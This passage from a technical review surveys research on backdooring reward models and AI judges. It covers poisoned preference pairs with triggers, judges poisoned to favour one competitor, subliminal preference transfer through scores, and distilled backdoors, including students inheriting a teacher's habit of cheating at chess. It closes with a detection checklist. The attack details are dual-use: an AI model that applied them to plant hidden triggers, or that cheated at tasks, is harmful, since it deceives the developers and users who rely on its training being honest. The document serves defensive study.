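Poisoned preferences have carried over to image generators more easily. In *BadReward*, Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025) built a reward model by training a small network on top of CLIP, whose weights stayed frozen. They added poisoned pairs equal to 3% of a 13,000-pair dataset, then used the reward model to train two versions of Stable Diffusion. The attack was meant to make an ordinary word or phrase in the prompt, the trigger, add an unrequested feature to the image. These are the results on 100 new prompts per trigger, for poisoned images made with Stable Diffusion 3.5.

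| Trigger in the prompt | Planted feature | SD 1.4, clean | SD 1.4, poisoned | SD Turbo, clean | SD Turbo, poisoned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "old" | Eyeglasses | 11% | 81% | 10% | 85% |
| "attractive lady" | Black skin | 13% | 76% | 14% | 90% |
| "traffic accident" | Blood | 8% | 59% | 2% | 75% |

The attack was less reliable with other image sources. With images from Stable Diffusion XL, the share of SD Turbo's accident pictures showing blood rose only from 2% to 6%.

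Duan and colleagues deliberately chose features that the clean generators already produced occasionally. In the formula with β = 1, a bonus of 4 raises a feature's frequency from 10% to 86%, but it raises a one-in-a-million feature only to about 1 in 18,000.

In a second version of the attack, honest annotators applied all the labels. The attacker altered harmless-looking pictures so that an unmodified CLIP encoded them as if they contained the planted feature. The success rate was 73–83%, down from 92–100% in the first version. Because many reward models reuse the same public encoder, an attacker can prepare such pictures without seeing the reward model.

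### Judges that favour one competitor

A corrupted judge can do damage even when it isn't used to train a model, for instance when it ranks models on a leaderboard. Tong and colleagues built a judge to score answers from 1 to 5, and it normally gave the attacker's model an average of 1.4. After they poisoned 1% of the judge's training data, the average rose to 4.6, and 81% of the answers got the top score.

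In that test the attacker could choose which examples to poison and change their labels. At a poisoning rate of 10%, an attacker with that much control raised the average from 1.5 to 4.9. An attacker who could add a trigger to the text but not change any labels had much less effect, raising it from 1.3 to 2.3.

Tong and colleagues trained the attacker's model to put the trigger, a meaningless token, in every answer. They didn't train a policy on the judge's scores. A policy that hadn't been trained to insert the token would hardly ever write it by chance, but it might well write in a style that acts as a trigger. When an attacker who could change labels but not choose the examples planted one such stylistic trigger, the judge gave top marks to 85% of answers, up from 14%. The judge's agreement with GPT-4o-mini on clean answers also fell from 43% to 24%, so a routine check might have caught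 the problem.

### Preferences that pass through scores alone

In all these attacks, the fault concerned something visible in the prompts or answers. Kim and Choi (2026), in *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, tested whether a judge's preference can reach a policy that is writing about something unrelated. The policy, or student, wrote lists of either invented words or numbers such as 4.27. The judge was a copy of the student's starting model, given a preference for one animal by either a system prompt or fine-tuning on 400 examples. It scored each list by the log probability that it would have written the list itself. The rules kept the animals' names out of the lists.

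The student trained with GRPO for 80 steps, using only its own lists and one judge's scores. Each run had a paired run with the same starting weights and prompts but a judge that preferred a different animal. The pairing was necessary because training also changes a student's preferences for reasons unrelated to the judge's preference, and these changes varied 1.4 to 8.5 times as much as the effect.

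For a judge that prefers elephants and a twin that prefers tigers, let B be the log-probability that the student names the elephant minus the log-probability that it names the tiger, averaged over 40 questions. The measure of transfer is

S = ½ · (change in B under the elephant judge − change in B under the tiger judge).

If B rises by 0.10 under the elephant judge and by 0.03 under the tiger judge, S is 0.035. The two students' odds of naming the elephant over the tiger then differ by a factor of e^0.07, or about 1.07.

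Kim and Choi tried 48 designs, combining two small students (Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen3 1.7B), two ways of giving the judge its preference, two kinds of list and six pairs of animals. They dropped two designs because the student wrote too few valid lists. They found transfer in 17 designs at a 5% false-discovery rate, meaning about one in 20 such findings should be a fluke. All 17 shifts were in the judge's direction, and six came from lists of numbers. The shifts were small, with the odds differing by 2% to 18%. In the other designs, the effect could be absent or too small to detect.

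They explain the results with four stages, any of which can fail:

1. **Emission:** the preference has to show up in the judge's scores. Judges gave higher scores to invented words that shared letters with their animal's name. With numbers, each animal came with a bias toward larger or smaller ones. The preference was measurable in 45 of the 46 designs.
2. **Absorption:** the lists that the judge favours also have to be ones that move the student toward the animal.
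3. **Transfer:** these small pushes have to add up over the 80 steps. In some designs their direction changed during training.
4. **Behaviour:** the shift in probabilities has to change what the student says.

Absorption is the least intuitive stage. To a first approximation, one training step gives

change in B ≈ η · sum of A · k over the lists,

where η is the learning rate, A is how far a list scored above its group's average, and k is how much B rises when the student becomes more likely to write that list. Take two lists with k = 3 and k = 1. If the elephant judge gives them A = 1 and A = −1, the sum is 2, and if the tiger judge gives the opposite, it is −2. The two students move apart. If both lists had k = 3, both sums would be zero. The judges would disagree just as strongly, but neither preference would reach the student.

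A further experiment supports this account. In two of the designs, Kim and Choi replaced each judge's score with the average of the two judges' scores. This removed only the part of the reward where the judges differed, which made up a few per cent of its variation. The students changed as much overall as before, but the transfer disappeared.

The preference seldom showed up in the student's answers. Kim and Choi sampled answers in 12 designs and saw a shift in two, which is too few to rule out chance. Transfer occurred in five of six designs when the system prompt said that the judge loved the animal, and still occurred in three when it said that the judge hated it. Much of the effect seems to come from simply having the animal's name in the prompt.

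They didn't detect transfer from any judge built on the other model family, or from larger judges with 8 billion parameters, even those from the student's own family. Those judges' scores still showed the preference, but favoured different lists. This suggests that the hidden route is mainly a risk when the judge and the policy start from the same model.

### Rude, harsh and persuasive judges

Kim and Choi repeated the experiment with judges that had a preference for rudeness, harshness or persuasiveness, each paired with a judge that had the opposite preference. The student still wrote only lists. Each figure is the average shift at step 80 divided by its spread across 40 pairs of runs, so it measures the shift's consistency rather than its size.

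| Judge's preference | Llama, words | Llama, numbers | Qwen, words | Qwen, numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rude over polite | −0.06 | −0.01 | 0.20 | −0.57† |
| Harsh over gentle | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.95† | 0.62† |
| Persuasive over neutral | 0.10 | 0.51† | 0.42† | −0.41† |

† Statistically significant.

Four of the six significant shifts were toward the judge's preference and two were away from it, so a developer can't assume that a polite judge will make a policy more polite this way. Some of the shifts also affected how likely the student was to give particular answers about its own manner. In three Qwen designs, the implied change in these probabilities was up to one percentage point toward the judge's preference.

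These effects are tiny, and the students were very small models. The judges also scored by likelihood, so nobody knows whether a reward head would pass on a preference in this way. In normal training the answers are about real subjects, and a judge biased toward harshness can reward harsh answers directly. That probably matters much more than the hidden effect, but the hidden effect is still troubling because a reviewer who read every answer and every score would see nothing wrong.

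### Learning from a teacher's text

Researchers first observed this effect, which they call subliminal learning, in students trained on another model's text. Text can carry far more information than one score per answer, and the results are correspondingly stronger. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a Qwen3.5-9B teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. They then trained a student with the same base model only on number sequences that the teacher had written. The student answered in French on 23.5% of prompts with a female name, compared with 95.5% for the teacher, and on none with a male name.

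The student had an advantage in that test because it learned from the teacher's probabilities for up to 32 possible next tokens at each position. When it was trained on only the numbers, the backdoor still appeared, but training took 4.5 million sequences instead of 90,000, and the rate peaked at 17%. A tendency to cheat also passed to students. Students of a teacher that cheated at computer chess tried to cheat in 58% of games, compared with 11% for the original model.

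As with judges, whether the teacher and student share a base model seems to matter. A Qwen teacher's skill at counting letters passed to a Qwen student but not to a student built on NVIDIA's Nemotron.

Distillation may not remove a backdoor if the student starts from the same base model as the suspect teacher, even if the trigger is left out of the training data. The risk is probably smaller for a student that learns only from a reward model's scores, because it gets much less information, but starting the student from a different base would be safer.

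### Planted and inherited faults

Most of these faults came from poisoned data or a judge's instructions, not from a base model that someone else had trained, so only some of the findings apply to inherited faults.

| Study | Where the fault was | Did a policy train on the scores? |
|---|---|---|
| Shi and colleagues | Reward model's training data | Yes |
| Rando and Tramèr | Preference pairs and the starting model | Yes |
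| Sanderson and colleagues | Preference pairs, fine-tuning examples or both | Yes |
| Duan and colleagues | Preference pairs; the encoder was clean | Yes |
| Tong and colleagues | Judge's training data | No |
| Kim and Choi | Judge's system prompt or fine-tuning | Yes |
| Christian and colleagues | Base model | No |

A fault in the reward model should affect the policy in the same way whatever its source, because the policy receives only the scores. A bonus of 5 has the same effect whether it comes from a dishonest annotator or from pretraining. An inherited fault therefore also needs the policy to produce the favoured answer during training before it can have an effect.

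The poisoning rates measure how much bad data it takes to corrupt a reward model, so they don't apply to a fault inherited from the pretrained model, which can be present even when a team trains only on clean pairs. The harm from an inherited fault depends on how much it still shifts the scores after reward training, and nobody has measured this for a backdoor.

Rando and Tramèr's trigger was in the prompts that the developer reused for reinforcement learning, but a phrase planted in a base model years earlier may never appear in the policy's training. An inherited bias doesn't need a trigger phrase, since it affects ordinary answers that the policy already writes. The preferences that Christian and colleagues measured are therefore more likely to reach a policy than a backdoor with an odd trigger, although their consequences could be much milder.

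The exception is when a team builds both the policy and the reward model on the same backdoored base model, because one trigger could then work on both. Sanderson and colleagues succeeded with a similar combination, though they planted the two halves through training data.

### Checking the trained policy

The most informative check is to train policies that differ only in their reward model. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) made this comparison in *The Trickle-Down Impact of Reward (In-)Consistency on RLHF* to study an ordinary weakness. They tested whether reward models built on a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model could match similar questions with the right answers. One question might ask about the primary colours in paint, for example, and another about those in light. The reward models were right 54% of the time, barely better than guessing, while people were right 83% of the time. Policies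 trained with a more consistent reward model gave more useful responses.

For Tern-RM, the check could go like this:

1. Before training, let the starting chatbot answer a few hundred prompts, and score the answers with both Tern-RM and a reward model built on another base. Look for differences that favour something the chatbot already does. If the scores come from a judge model built on the chatbot's own base, Kim and Choi's measures of emission and absorption can also give some warning.
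2. Train the chatbot with each reward model, using the same starting weights, prompts and settings. Repeat with several random seeds.
3. Save copies during training and test them all. In one of Kim and Choi's designs, the effect of a rude judge was clear at step 32 but not at step 80.
4. Count how often any suspicious phrases appear in the chatbot's answers as training goes on. A phrase that keeps getting more common may be earning a bonus.
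5. Retest every suspected trigger in the trained chatbot, with and without the phrase in the prompt. Do this even if the phrase hardly affected Tern-RM's scores, since the chatbot may have a fault of its own.

For step 5, Rando and Tramèr removed the trigger from the prompt and then scored the answers with a clean reward model, so any difference in the scores came from the answers alone. Sanderson and colleagues also read the answers themselves, which is slower but doesn't require a clean reward model.

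Suppose the suspected trigger is the name of a loyalty scheme, and the company counts how often the chatbot offers a refund the rules don't allow. It might get these results from 300 prompts.

| | Name absent | Name present |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot trained with Tern-RM | 4% | 19% |
| Chatbot trained with the other reward model | 4% | 6% |

The name adds 15 percentage points under Tern-RM and 2 under the other reward model. The 13-point difference has a standard error of about 3 points, so sampling error is unlikely to explain it. Both chatbots started from the same weights, so Tern-RM is the likely cause if the pattern holds across seeds. If the name had added 15 points under both reward models, the company would have had reason to suspect the chatbots' starting model, or the prompts and preference data the two runs shared.
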